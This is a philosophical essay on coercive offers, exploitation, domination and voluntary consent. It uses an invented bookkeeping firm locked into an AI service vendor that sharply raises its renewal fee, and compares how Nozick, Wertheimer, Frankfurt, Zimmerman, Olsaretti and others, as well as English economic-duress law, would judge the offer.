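# Coercive offers, exploitation and consent when people depend on AI

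## Offers, consent and dependence on AI

Philosophers who write about exchange ask what one party may propose to another, and how far the other's agreement justifies the exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) begins its history of the subject with Aristotle, who thought that a just exchange must be proportional in value. It then turns to Thomas Aquinas, who worried that a seller might charge more than a thing is worth and, separately, that people who borrow out of need do not agree to the interest entirely freely. Modern writers raise the same two worries about sweatshop wages, payments to volunteers in drug trials and the price of generators after a natural disaster.

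AI services can raise the same worries in ordinary business. A company that hands its daily work to an AI service may find after a few years that it can't easily take the work back, and its supplier may know this. The company is then dependent on the supplier, meaning that it needs what the supplier provides and would find it hard to leave. Dependence is common and often harmless (most households depend on an electricity company), but it starts to matter when the supplier makes a new offer.

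### A renewal that beats the alternative

An invented bookkeeping firm made a profit of 3,000 a month before it bought an AI service. With the service, it makes 5,000 a month before the fee, which was originally 500. Serving the firm costs the vendor 200 a month. Three years later, the staff who used to do the work have left, the records are in the vendor's format, and the firm would make only 500 a month without the service. The vendor now offers to renew at 4,000 a month.

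| Situation | Firm's earnings before the fee | Fee | Firm's profit | Vendor's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the service | 3,000 | none | 3,000 | 0 |
| First contract | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 | 300 |
| Renewal | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| No renewal | 500 | none | 500 | 0 |

The firm earns 1,000 if the owner accepts and 500 if she refuses, so an owner who wants to stay in business accepts. Nobody has lied to her, and she can compare the figures as well as the vendor can. But the vendor is charging eight times as much for the same service, which still costs it 200 to provide. The firm will earn a third of what it earned before it had any AI.

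The firm's fallback, meaning what it would have if the two sides reached no agreement, has dropped from 3,000 to 500. Its exit cost, meaning what it loses by leaving, has risen. At the old fee, leaving in the first month would have cost the firm 1,500 a month (4,500 less 3,000), while leaving now would cost it 4,000 (4,500 less 500). The vendor can therefore raise the fee by 4,000, from 500 to 4,500, before the owner does as well by leaving. The new fee is 500 below that limit.

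This doesn't mean the first contract was a mistake. If the figures held steady for three years, the firm made 54,000 more than it would have on its own, and it would take 27 months at the renewal price to lose that gain.

The vendor also has a decent defence. If it had simply closed down, the firm would be at 500, and few people would blame a company for closing. The vendor can argue that an offer that lifts the firm to 1,000 cannot be worse than that. Philosophers call the general form of this argument the nonworseness claim, which says that if someone has a right not to deal with you at all, then a deal that you both agree to and both gain from, and that harms nobody else, cannot be worse than no deal. Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. An obvious premise to question in this case is the right not to deal, since it is far from clear that a vendor may walk away as freely after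 three years as it could have on the first day, when the firm still had its staff.

### What the owner's agreement does

Consent changes what other people may do. If the vendor took 4,000 a month from the firm's account without asking, that would be theft. Once the owner agrees, it is a payment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that some philosophers speak of consent's moral "magic" for this reason. Consent is limited, though, because a person always consents to something under a particular description. When the owner agreed to bookkeeping at 500, she did not agree to bookkeeping at 4,000, or to the vendor selling her clients' files. The vendor has to ask again before charging the new fee, and it has done so.

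The agreement works this way only if it is valid. On the usual account, which comes mostly from medical ethics, the person must be competent to make the decision, be informed about what she is agreeing to, and agree voluntarily. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a paper on how much a consenting person has to understand, starts from much the same conditions.

A grown woman who runs a business is competent to consent. The information requirement is easy to meet at the renewal, where the price is on the page, and harder to meet for the original contract. Bioethicists disagree about whether the other side need only disclose the facts or the person must also understand them. A customer can read a clause about file formats without realizing that it will make leaving expensive three years later. In deciding what must be disclosed, some courts have asked what professionals in the field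 normally mention, others what a reasonable person would want to know, and others what this particular person would have wanted to know.

Most of the difficulty with consent concerns voluntariness. Nearly everyone agrees that coerced consent isn't voluntary. Practitioners of medical ethics also worry about undue inducement, a reward so attractive that it clouds the recipient's judgement, and about people who say yes because they have no decent alternative. Philosophers are much less sure that either of these invalidates consent. Voluntariness also comes in degrees, and valid consent may require more of it when the stakes are higher.

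Medicine probably sets a higher bar for consent than commerce does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on informed consent describes a doctor who invites her own patient into a study she runs. He fears that his care will suffer if he declines. Many people regard his consent as suspect even if she never hinted at or intended this, because he depends on her and cannot rule it out. A firm that can't leave its vendor has a similar reason to agree to whatever the vendor suggests next, such as an extra module or looser terms on data. But vendors aren't doctors, and a business customer may not be able to claim everything that a patient can.

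Even fully valid consent only gives the vendor permission to take the 4,000. The owner can still have grounds for complaint.

### Coercion, exploitation and domination

Coercion means getting someone to act by a threat that leaves them no reasonable choice. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is the usual starting point according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, proposes two tests. The proposer must indicate that refusing will leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice except to give in. Whether "pay 4,000 or we switch it off" passes the first test depends on the baseline, the situation to which the proposal is compared, and theorists choose baselines differently. Some theorists also count certain offers as coercive. Joan McGregor, for example, thinks a party with much greater bargaining power coerces when it takes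 advantage of someone who has nowhere else to go and faces a serious loss. All these accounts locate the wrong in how the other party obtained consent.

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone. "Unfair" matters here, since a chess player who goes for a weakness in her opponent's defence does nothing wrong. The standard example is a hiker, lost in the desert, who pays a stranger $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than if the stranger had never come by, and worse off than if the stranger had asked a fair price. Both comparisons are correct. Someone who accuses the stranger of exploitation is making the second one, and the hiker can make it while being very glad that the stranger turned up. The bookkeeping firm stands in the same place, at 1,000 instead of 500, and short of whatever it would have had on fair terms. (What counts as fair is hard to pin down, and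 theorists have measured it by equal gains, by basic needs and by the price in a competitive market, among other things.)

A person is dominated when someone else has the power to set terms for her or interfere with her at will, even if they never use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) uses the example of a kind slaveholder, who may leave the people he enslaves alone for years though they still live at his discretion. An employer who can dismiss workers at will has a milder version of the same power, even if he never dismisses anyone. Theorists disagree about whether power must be exercised at some point to count as domination, but most accept that a person can be dominated while nobody is doing anything to her.

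Small changes to the example pull these complaints apart:

- The vendor threatens to wipe the firm's own client records unless the owner renews at the old fee of 500. That is coercion, at a price she used to be happy to pay.
- A consultant whom the firm will never meet again charges an outrageous sum to recover one lost file on the night before a tax deadline. That looks like exploitation, and it gives the consultant no lasting power over anybody.
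- The vendor renews at 500 with its best wishes, and the firm is as unable to leave as ever. Nobody has threatened or overcharged the owner, but the vendor can ask for 4,000 next year if it likes, and she will have to plan around that.

Nicholas Vrousalis separates the concepts less sharply. He defines exploitation as domination that enriches the dominator, and denies that it has to be unfair. Richard Arneson replies that profiting from someone's need is hard to fault if the terms are fair. Someone who sells a hungry customer a sandwich at a normal price does this. Arneson's reply seems right about the sandwich, but it less obviously covers a seller the customer relies on every day.

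### Dependence on a company and dependence on an AI system

In the example, the vendor is a company whose AI keeps the books, and people at the company set the fee at 4,000. The owner therefore depends on a firm that uses AI, and she knows where to send a complaint. Somebody there could see what the fee would do to her, and the company gains from the fee and could lower it at any time.

A company might also let a pricing system quote each customer's renewal fee and rarely check the quotes. This is harder to complain about in practice, but customers still depend on the company as long as it collects the money and can overrule the system. Neorepublicans, who hold that freedom means not living under someone else's uncontrolled power, say the same about institutions in general, which they see as a means by which people dominate others.

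Dependence would be different if an AI system set its own terms, deciding what work it would do, for whom and in return for what, and no person could revise its decisions. The closest example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination is what Varoufakis calls "algo-bosses", algorithms that assign workloads to warehouse and delivery workers and cut their paid hours or fire them when they miss the algorithm's own efficiency standards. The workers typically have no way to contest this. The example matches only in part, because a company still runs the warehouse and keeps the proceeds.

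The distinction matters because some of the concepts depend only on the recipient's situation, while others also depend on the offerer. The firm's fallback is 500 and the owner's alternatives are poor, whoever or whatever quotes the fee. But exploitation requires someone who gains and, on Benjamin Ferguson's account, who believes or ought to have believed that the gains wrong the other party. A company can meet both requirements. Before saying that an AI system exploits anyone, one would have to settle whether it gains anything or holds such beliefs.

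Domination raises a similar difficulty. Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett hold that only agents can dominate, so bad weather, for example, cannot. A company can, since a group that organises itself to act on shared aims can be an agent. If an AI system that sets its own terms is not an agent, then on their view a firm could depend on it completely without being dominated by it. Theorists who think that structures and norms can also dominate could reject this conclusion.

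### Which questions to ask, and in what order

Anyone can use these questions to judge the renewal or a similar offer. A "yes" to any of them is a reason for complaint.

1. Is the proposal a threat?
2. Does the recipient lack an acceptable alternative?
3. Is the reward so attractive that it impairs the recipient's judgement?
4. Does the offerer take an unfair share of the gains?
5. Does the price take advantage of a desperate need?
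6. Does the recipient agree only because her options, and perhaps her preferences with them, narrowed earlier on?
7. Does the offerer fail in some duty to a party that depends on it?
8. Do many exchanges of this kind add up to an unacceptable outcome, even if each one passes on its own?
9. Can the offerer change the terms at will, whatever terms it is offering today?

Questions that could invalidate the consent come early, because there is little point in asking whether a price is fair if nobody validly agreed to it. Questions about the terms follow, then the history and relationship between the parties, and then issues too large to show up in a single deal.

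An offer that contains no threat can still have other faults. The person receiving it may have no decent alternative, as when a patient must choose between a drug with horrible side effects and death. Someone who does have a decent alternative may still get unfair terms. Will Kymlicka gives the example of a worker whose basic needs the state already covers and who takes a job for some spending money. Nothing forces him to work, but his employer can still underpay him. Even when the terms are fair now, the person accepting them may have no say in next year's terms.

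Coercion is a partial exception. On Wertheimer's account, it requires both a threat and the lack of a reasonable choice. If either is missing, there is no coercion, though there could still be exploitation or domination.

Wertheimer separates how wrong an exploitative deal is from whether outsiders should step in. The bookkeeping firm shows why the two questions differ. If a court agreed with the owner that 4,000 was exploitative and simply struck out the renewal, she would be left with 500.

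## Deciding whether a proposal is a threat or an offer

The vendor could write in its renewal letter, "If you pay 4,000 a month, we will go on keeping your books," which sounds like an offer, or "Unless you pay 4,000 a month, we will stop keeping your books," which sounds like a threat. The outcomes are the same under both wordings, 1,000 a month for the firm if the owner accepts and 500 if she refuses, so the wording can't settle whether the proposal is a threat or an offer. The distinction matters because most theorists hold that threats coerce and offers don't.

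### Nozick's conditions

Most recent work on coercion descends from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version of his analysis, a person P coerces a person Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. The claim indicates that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
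4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to make that consequence less likely.

The renewal seems to fit all six, with A being the owner's refusal to renew. The vendor wants to prevent A, and it tells her that the service will stop if she refuses, which would leave her with 500 instead of 1,000. She believes this and renews, partly to keep the service running.

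But an ordinary shopkeeper also seems to meet these conditions. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (Anderson, 2008) gives the example of a bookseller who raises his price, and so "threatens" to keep the book unless the buyer pays more. The conditions don't distinguish him from an armed robber unless we already know what a threat is.

A threat differs from an offer in its baseline, which here means how the listener would have fared without the proposal. The two can have the same form, since in both a conditional threat and an ordinary offer, P proposes to do something if and only if Q does something. A robber can say "your money or your life", and so, in effect, can a drug company selling a life-saving medicine.

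Once we have a baseline, we compare it with what happens if the recipient complies or what happens if she refuses, whichever she likes less. If that outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat; otherwise it is an offer. A robber's victim likes least the outcome in which she keeps her wallet and he hurts her. Normally she keeps her wallet and nobody hurts her, so he is threatening her. A customer who doesn't pay a travel salesman gets no holiday, which is how things normally stand, so the salesman is only making an offer. A boss who promises a bonus for working on Sunday and dismissal for staying at home is doing some of each, but the proposal counts as a threat under this procedure because dismissal is worse than the baseline.

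### Three baselines for the firm

The worse of the renewal letter's two outcomes for the owner is that the service stops and the firm makes 500 a month. Whether the letter is a threat depends on what figure we compare that 500 with.

| Baseline | Firm's profit at the baseline | If the owner refuses (500) | If the owner accepts (1,000) | The renewal is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service ends | 500 | no change | 500 better off | an offer |
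| Before dependence | 3,000 | 2,500 worse off | 2,000 worse off | a threat |
| Last year's terms | 4,500 | 4,000 worse off | 3,500 worse off | a threat |

The owner and the vendor could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the last column, because there is a sensible reason for using each baseline. The firm would make 500 if the vendor did what companies are normally allowed to do when a contract runs out, and 3,000 if the vendor had never come along. It made 4,500 last month and, unless somebody had warned her, the owner expected it to make the same next month.

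Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the column for refusing. The column for accepting bears on whether the deal is good, which is a separate question because people sometimes use threats to get others to accept good terms. Suppose the vendor had asked for only 1,000 a month. If the firm accepted, it would make 4,000, more than it made before it had any AI. On the 3,000 baseline the letter would still be a threat, because refusing would leave the firm 2,500 short.

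### Where prediction and morality part

Nozick's baseline is the "normal or natural or expected course of events". "Expected" can mean what we predict will happen or what we think people are morally required to do. The two usually agree, but they differ in Nozick's best-known example.

A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if and only if the slave does A. On the predictive baseline, this is an offer, because a slave who refuses is no worse off than usual. On the moral baseline, it is a threat, because a slave who refuses is much worse off than he should be, since nobody should be beating or owning him. Most people think a slave who does A to escape the beating acts under a threat, which suggests the moral baseline is the right one.

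But Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, recounts a case of Nozick's that goes the other way. A drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 announces that from now on the addict must also perform some unpleasant task. If the supplier morally ought not to supply the drug at all, the moral baseline makes this an offer. Nozick thought it was a threat, so he proposed that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the course of events in which nobody beats him, and the addict prefers the one in which he gets his dose for $20.

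This rule favors the bookkeeping firm, perhaps too much. If the owner expected last year's terms and the vendor doesn't owe her terms that good, she'll naturally prefer the 4,500 baseline, and the letter becomes a threat. By the same reasoning, nearly any seller who raises the price on a regular customer is threatening her. Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline on these grounds. Zimmerman agrees, and adds that if the buyer can get a better price from someone else, the new price is merely unattractive. Michael Gorr went further than Nozick and let the recipient's preferences settle every case, which has even odder results. Workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who fires shirkers seems to be coercing them.

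Last year's terms do make a solid baseline while the contract is still running. Anderson imagines a bookseller who agrees a price, notices how eager the buyer is, and refuses to hand over the book unless he gets more. Theorists might argue about whether this is coercion or only bad faith, but the buyer can point to an agreed price, which is a firmer baseline than habit. A vendor that demanded 4,000 in the middle of a fixed term at 500 would be doing the same thing as the bookseller. After the term ends, the owner has to show that she was entitled to more than the contract gave her.

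### The rival tests

Alan Wertheimer would start with that question, since his baseline is how well off she ought to be. If the vendor owes her nothing after the contract expires, her baseline is 500 and the letter is an offer. If it owes her, say, a year at the old price while she hires new staff, the letter is a threat. The ethics course handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) gives the example of someone who will rescue a drowning man for $10,000. This is an offer by the predictive test, since the man would otherwise drown, but a threat by the moral test if the rescuer has a duty to pull him out anyway.

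There is a good argument for building morality into the definition of coercion. Maximilian Kiener's entry on coercion in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* compares a boss who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". The penalty is the same, but defenders of views like Wertheimer's say that only the first proposal coerces, because it is illegitimate. Their opponents answer with a police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot. The officer's threat is legitimate, but it certainly looks coercive.

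Zimmerman has a deeper complaint. People who argue about whether employers coerce workers think they are arguing about freedom. If coercion depends on prior rights, they must settle who has which rights before they can say whether anyone coerced anyone, and by then the answer hardly matters. The owner of the bookkeeping firm faces the same problem. To show on Wertheimer's account that the vendor threatened her, she must first show that it would wrong her by leaving, and after that she hardly needs to call it coercion. This seems to me a real weakness in the moral test, though not a fatal one, because a person can have a right to something and still want to know whether the other side used it to pressure them.

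According to *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), another handout from the same course, Frankfurt replaces Nozick's baseline with what would have happened had the proposer never intervened. By this test, a merchant who raises his price is only making a poorer offer. The vendor's case is less clear. If the vendor hadn't sent the letter but the contract had still expired, the firm would make 500. If the vendor had never been involved, it would make 3,000. The baseline depends on how far back the "intervention" goes, which Frankfurt's test leaves open.

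He also allows that refusing to provide a benefit can be a threat when the proposer has the recipient in his power. This requires that the recipient can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, that she needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and that the proposer demands something unfair or improper in return. The owner probably meets the first two conditions, and whether he meets the third depends on the size of the fee. Zimmerman doubts that the demand must always be improper, and borrows a counterexample from Daniel Lyons. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and his cause is just, but he is still making a coercive threat.

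On Frankfurt's view, a threat is coercive only if it arouses a desire that the victim can't control, as with someone so terrified of bees that he'll do anything to avoid a sting. An owner who compares 1,000 with 500 and signs because 1,000 is more has not lost control, and so is not coerced on this view. Few other theorists require this much.

Joel Feinberg judged coercion by the pressure on the recipient's will, without using baselines. He also required the coercer to have intervened in the victim's options and gained control of them, so that she can't both refuse the demand and escape the unwelcome result. This requirement is the more useful part of his account for this case. Someone who merely quotes a price to a desperate customer doesn't meet it. But Feinberg was less strict about offers. He thought a millionaire coerces a poor woman by offering to pay for her child's life-saving treatment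 on condition that she has sex with him, even though he did nothing to make her poor. If pressure alone can coerce, so can a very tempting offer, or a trivial threat to someone with an unusual phobia.

McGregor's account is based on the use of superior bargaining power, so it clearly counts the renewal as coercive if a drop to 500 a month is a serious enough loss. How the firm became dependent makes no difference on her account.

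Scott Anderson thinks this debate has paid too little attention to the coercer. The central cases in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) are jailers, police and armed robbers, who can stop other people from doing almost anything. Credible threats rest on that kind of power. When Smith threatens to smash Jones's car unless Jones pays him $50, we should ask why Jones can't put the car in a garage, what Smith gains by carrying out the threat, whether Jones could retaliate, and why the police won't help.

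If the owner refuses, switching off the service earns the vendor nothing, while renewing at the old fee would earn it 300 a month. A vendor with only one customer would therefore be foolish to carry out its threat, but one with thousands might do so to make the other customers believe the letters they receive. Anderson notes that states and mafias have the same reason to carry out their threats.

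He accepts that economic power can coerce, but mainly where one party or a few colluders control something crucial, such as food, housing, banking or employment. He thinks that where there are many sellers, a refusal to trade is usually just an inconvenience. There may be dozens of bookkeeping services in the firm's town, but the vendor comes close to being a monopolist for this firm because no one else can read the format its records are in.

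### When the offerer made the dependence

Anderson distinguishes finding a man in a deep hole from digging the hole and pushing him in. A rescuer who finds him there can behave very badly, but building up power over others and using it to put them in a hole is more alarming. (Hardship that the offerer did not cause raises the problem of acceptable alternatives, discussed next.) Anderson also leaves out cases in which people put themselves in someone else's power through their own fault. The vendor will say this is such a case, since the owner chose to let her staff go.

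Zimmerman built his account of coercive offers around this point. Like Nozick, he starts from the normally expected course of events, but he uses no moral baseline. He concedes that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, because the slave would rather do A than take the beating. The offer is coercive because the slave would much prefer a starting point in which he isn't a slave. Everybody would prefer a better starting point, so Zimmerman adds two conditions. The better starting point must be feasible, and the person making the offer must be actively preventing the recipient from having it.

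The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a destitute man on an island. An employer offers him work for a pittance that will keep him alive. If the employer has also been stopping anyone from building boats, so the man can't leave for better work, Zimmerman would call the offer coercive, because the fair comparison is with the life the man could have had if he could leave.

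In Zimmerman's example, factory owner A kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island beach, and comes back the next day to offer him a terrible job. Factory owner B, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, gets there before A and offers the worker an equally terrible job. Both exploit him if the wages are unfair, but only A coerces him. Zimmerman says A has wronged the worker twice, by making him vulnerable and then by taking advantage of that vulnerability.

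One reply, set out in the encyclopedia, is that the ban on boats coerces the islander, and the wage offer adds only a bad wage. On this view, we can still say that threats coerce and offers don't, as long as we remember that people sometimes use coercion to gain a strong bargaining position. The entry suggests that the disagreement may be more about words than substance.

I think the reply is right about where the coercion happens, since it explains why B's offer isn't coercive even though B uses the same words as A. It also points to the obvious remedy, which is to let the man build his boat and see whether he still wants the job. But it doesn't make A's contract valid, because A made refusing ruinous for the man by kidnapping him, and can hardly treat the kidnapping as a separate matter when he relies on the man's signature.

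Frankfurt would object to this focus on causes. He argues that a man who avoids a road because someone will start an avalanche there is no freer than a man who avoids it because of a natural avalanche. Zimmerman grants that the two men may be equally unfree, but he asks whether a particular person made them unfree, and a storm that strands a worker on an island can't coerce him.

### Three histories of the vendor

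The renewal letter could have any of three histories behind it, with the same numbers in each.

In the simplest version, the vendor simply sold a good service. The firm no longer needed its bookkeepers, and the records ended up in the vendor's format because the software happened to store them that way. In another, the vendor set a low price, hoping that customers would dismiss their staff and come to depend on the service. It charged 500, though the firm would have gained from the first contract at any fee under 2,000 (5,000 less the 3,000 it made alone). In the last, the vendor removed the feature that let customers download their records in a standard format, a month before it sent the letter.

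| Account | Did nothing special | Priced low to lock customers in | Blocked the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheimer | Threat only if it owes her better terms | The same | Threat if she has a right to her records |
| Frankfurt | Threat if the price is improper | The same | The same |
| Feinberg | Coercive only if pressure is enough | The same | Coercive if the pressure is strong, and it has closed her way out |
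| McGregor | Coercive if it uses its power | The same | The same |
| Anderson | Probably not coercive | Doubtful | Probably coercive |
| Zimmerman | Exploitative at most | Doubtful | Coercive offer |

Low pricing is harder to classify. Zimmerman thinks intentions sometimes matter, and compares two prosecutors. One charges a suspect with drug trafficking because he has a strong case, and later offers a lesser charge in return for evidence. The other has a weak case, and brings the serious charge to scare the suspect into a plea. Intuitively, Zimmerman finds only the second prosecutor's offer coercive, though he admits he doesn't know when intention is required. A memo showing that the vendor wanted its customers to be helpless would make the vendor look more like the second prosecutor.

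Still, the prosecutor did something to the suspect, while the vendor gave the firm a discount. The owner could have taken the discount and kept a part-time bookkeeper. She may complain about what the vendor concealed when it lured her with a low price, but it's hard to see how the low price prevented her from doing anything. I'd change my mind if the discount had also driven every rival service out of business. Zimmerman thinks that someone who quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges an infected customer an outrageous price coerces the customer. If all the other penicillin in the world had been destroyed by accident, the same price would only be exploitation.

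Blocking the export is a much clearer case. Suppose that with usable records the owner could rehire and make 2,500 a month without the service. That is her baseline, since she would have those records if the vendor had left the download alone. Refusing the renewal now leaves her 2,000 a month below it. With the records, she would have no reason to pay more than 2,500 for the service, because she makes 5,000 with it before the fee and could make 2,500 without it. The vendor charges 4,000, so 1,500 of the monthly fee exists only because it removed the download, whatever one thinks a fair price would be.

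Preventing a better situation isn't always this easy to distinguish from merely not helping. An encyclopedia entry that shares Zimmerman's title, *Coercive Wage Offers*, reports Lawrence Alexander's objection that capitalists could always give workers all their capital for nothing, which workers would like. If keeping the capital counts as "preventing" that better situation, almost every wage offer is coercive. Similarly, the vendor could always renew at 500, and one might say that by refusing, it "prevents" the firm from making 4,500.

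Zimmerman thinks the offerer's costs count in deciding whether the better situation was feasible if it merely failed to provide something, but not if it actively stood in the way. A slave owner, for example, can't argue that freeing his slaves would be expensive. So a vendor that never built an export tool can cite the cost of building one, but a vendor that removed a working tool can't cite the cost of restoring it. The distinction doesn't clearly settle cases in between, such as a vendor that never built the tool because it noticed that customers without one don't leave. Zimmerman is stricter about obstacles that someone else created. He holds that a slave owner who didn't do the original enslaving still coerces the slave if he stops him from freeing himself. A company that buys the vendor and keeps the block in place is in a similar position.

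### Economic duress

Courts face a similar problem. In English law, a party can escape a contract made under economic duress, which requires illegitimate pressure. A threat to do something unlawful, including breaking a contract, counts as illegitimate, but a threat to do something lawful usually doesn't. The owner would therefore have a much better case against a demand for 4,000 in the middle of a fixed term than against the same demand at renewal, when the vendor is threatening only to stop doing something it no longer has to do.

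The leading case on lawful threats is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel was a small family travel agency that sold almost only plane tickets to and from Pakistan. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021), Pakistan International was the only airline operating those flights and could end the agency arrangement at one month's notice. After a dispute about commission, the airline gave notice and offered a new contract that required the agency to give up its past claims. The agency signed, and later asked the courts to set the contract aside.

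The agent clearly depended on the airline. The High Court ruled for the agent, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the airline, and in August 2021 the Supreme Court agreed that the contract stood. One difficulty for the agent was that the airline genuinely believed it was entitled to make its demand.

Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, a law firm's briefing, reports that the judges confirmed that lawful threats can amount to duress, but cited only two sets of circumstances in which the doctrine may apply. The first is close to blackmail, where someone uses knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit. In the second, a party that has exposed itself to a legal claim uses illegitimate means to weaken the claimant's position and force them to drop the claim. Enyo Law's *Supreme Court rules on the limits of lawful act economic duress* (2021) notes that the court expected such cases to be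 rare in commerce.

The English approach is much nearer to Zimmerman than to McGregor. Deliberately using great bargaining power was not enough to undo the contract, but putting the other side in a weak position can be. The English category is narrower than Zimmerman's, though, because it concerns claims that the weaker party gives up and requires illegitimate means. A vendor that only used its bargaining power could probably enforce its 4,000 a month. The owner would have her best chance if the vendor had broken the original contract by blocking her records, and then refused to renew unless she dropped her complaint about the block.

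## Checking whether the recipient had an acceptable alternative

Suppose the vendor has only sold the firm a good service and owes it nothing after the contract ends. On most accounts, the renewal letter is then an offer, and nobody has coerced the owner. But she has to choose between 1,000 a month and 500. If 500 would put the firm out of business, she may feel that she has no choice, and it isn't obvious that she signs voluntarily.

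Older writers would mostly have said that a signature given to avoid a bad year is voluntary. Aquinas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that someone who acts from fear of threatened violence still acts voluntarily, and Hobbes wrote that "covenants extorted by fear are valid". If that is right, the signature is surely voluntary too. John Stuart Mill had a stricter standard. The law of his day gave a wife's earnings to her husband and compelled her to live with him, and Mill saw some ground for regarding everything she did as coerced.

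### When everyone acts within their rights

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that a choice made without an acceptable alternative is still voluntary if nature narrowed the person's options. If other people narrowed them, the choice is voluntary as long as those people had a right to act as they did.

Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry, and who all rank the other sex in the same order. The top two marry each other. The next two would have preferred them but settle for each other, and so on down to the last pair, who can marry each other or stay single. Nozick says the last two marry voluntarily, because everyone else acted within their rights. He says the same about a worker who must choose between a bad job and starvation. The owner's former staff had every right to find other work, and rival services had every right not to support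 the vendor's file format, so on this view she renews voluntarily.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that Nozick's test gives the wrong answer about prisoners. If a man is in prison after a fair trial, the guards have a right to keep him there, so by Nozick's reasoning nobody is forcing him to stay. But the guards clearly are forcing him, though they may be right to. The test also creates a problem for people who defend markets by pointing out that everyone agreed voluntarily, because if "voluntarily" only means that nobody violated anyone's rights, the agreement adds nothing to the defence.

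Serena Olsaretti proposes a different test in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She argues that a choice is nonvoluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. It doesn't matter whether whoever removed the alternatives had a right to, or who that was.

She illustrates this with two cities. Daisy lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave and wants to, but she stays nonvoluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she loves the place and has never wanted to go.

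Wendy's case shows why the definition includes the word "because". The owner of a bookkeeping firm who would rather earn 1,000 a month than manage staff again renews voluntarily, even if leaving would ruin her. Ben Colburn objects that the person's beliefs should matter more than her actual options. If the owner wrongly believes that nobody else can convert her records, she will sign for the same reason as someone for whom this is true. His objection seems right, and it gives the vendor a reason to correct such a mistake rather than profit from it.

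"Acceptable" is the harder word to define. Olsaretti prefers an objective standard, such as whether the alternative meets the person's basic needs. If the standard were what the person is willing to put up with, a collector who couldn't bear to lose an auction would be buying nonvoluntarily. But on Olsaretti's standard the owner probably does have an acceptable alternative, because she could close the firm and work for another one. Few business customers would ever lack an acceptable alternative in this sense.

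Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), has a broader idea of need. He counts what a person requires to carry on with the life she has already begun, so losing a firm that she spent twenty years building is worse than the fall in income suggests. Raz also insists that options must be varied and must matter. In one of his examples, a man stuck at the bottom of a pit with enough food has only trivial choices, such as when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. In another, a woman on an island has only desperate choices, because she spends every waking moment escaping a wild beast. If a vendor offers the owner five subscription plans and a choice of report templates, but every plan costs about 4,000, her options are something like the man's.

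Cohen asked whether workers under capitalism are forced to sell their labour. Defenders of capitalism argue that since some workers save up and open a shop, the others could too. In response, Cohen imagines ten people in a locked room with one key. Whoever picks it up can leave, but the door then locks for good behind them. Each of the ten is free to leave as long as nobody else is trying to, but they are not free to leave as a group.

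The vendor's customers could be in the same position. Suppose forty local firms use the service and three bookkeepers are looking for work. The vendor can truthfully tell any one owner that she could hire a bookkeeper and leave, but at most three of the forty owners could do so.

### Desperate bargains and necessary surgery

Some societies forbid certain bargains because the people who would strike them have no decent alternative. Michael Walzer calls these desperate exchanges, or trades of last resort, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He gives the eight-hour day, the minimum wage, and health and safety laws as examples of rules against them, since they keep workers from competing for work by accepting terms below a set minimum. Mill had similarly argued that children should not be permitted to work long hours, "for if permitted it may always be compelled". Walzer concedes that people will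 always dispute what counts as desperate.

In Feinberg's "lecherous millionaire" case, a man will pay for a child's life-saving operation only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thought the offer coercive, but accepted that it enlarges her freedom in one way, by giving her an option she didn't have before. Under Olsaretti's test, the mother's choice is nonvoluntary whether or not anyone coerced her, because she makes it to avoid her child's death.

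But a patient with a ruptured appendix must also have an operation or die. She agrees because she has no acceptable alternative, so her choice is nonvoluntary by the same test, yet practically everyone thinks her consent is valid. If nonvoluntary consent were never valid, her surgeon would be assaulting her, and nobody could lawfully operate on the people who most need surgery.

This is a very strong reply to the view that a lack of alternatives is enough to void consent. It doesn't refute Olsaretti's account of voluntariness, since one can accept that the patient had no real choice and still hold that her consent is valid. But it does mean that showing she lacked an acceptable alternative can't settle whether the other side may rely on her agreement.

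The surgeon and the millionaire do differ, though, in what they ask for. The surgeon asks permission to do the very thing that the patient needs, and can't help her without it. The millionaire could pay for the operation without touching the mother. Her consent to sex does nothing for the child except satisfy a condition that he chose to attach. So when someone has no alternative, it is worth separating what she must agree to in order to get help from what the helper has added. The owner has to let the vendor's software read her clients' files if it is to keep the books, and her permission for that is like the patient's. A clause that lets the vendor sell the same files to advertisers is an addition. (The fee is harder to classify, because the vendor has to charge something, and how much is a question about fair division.)

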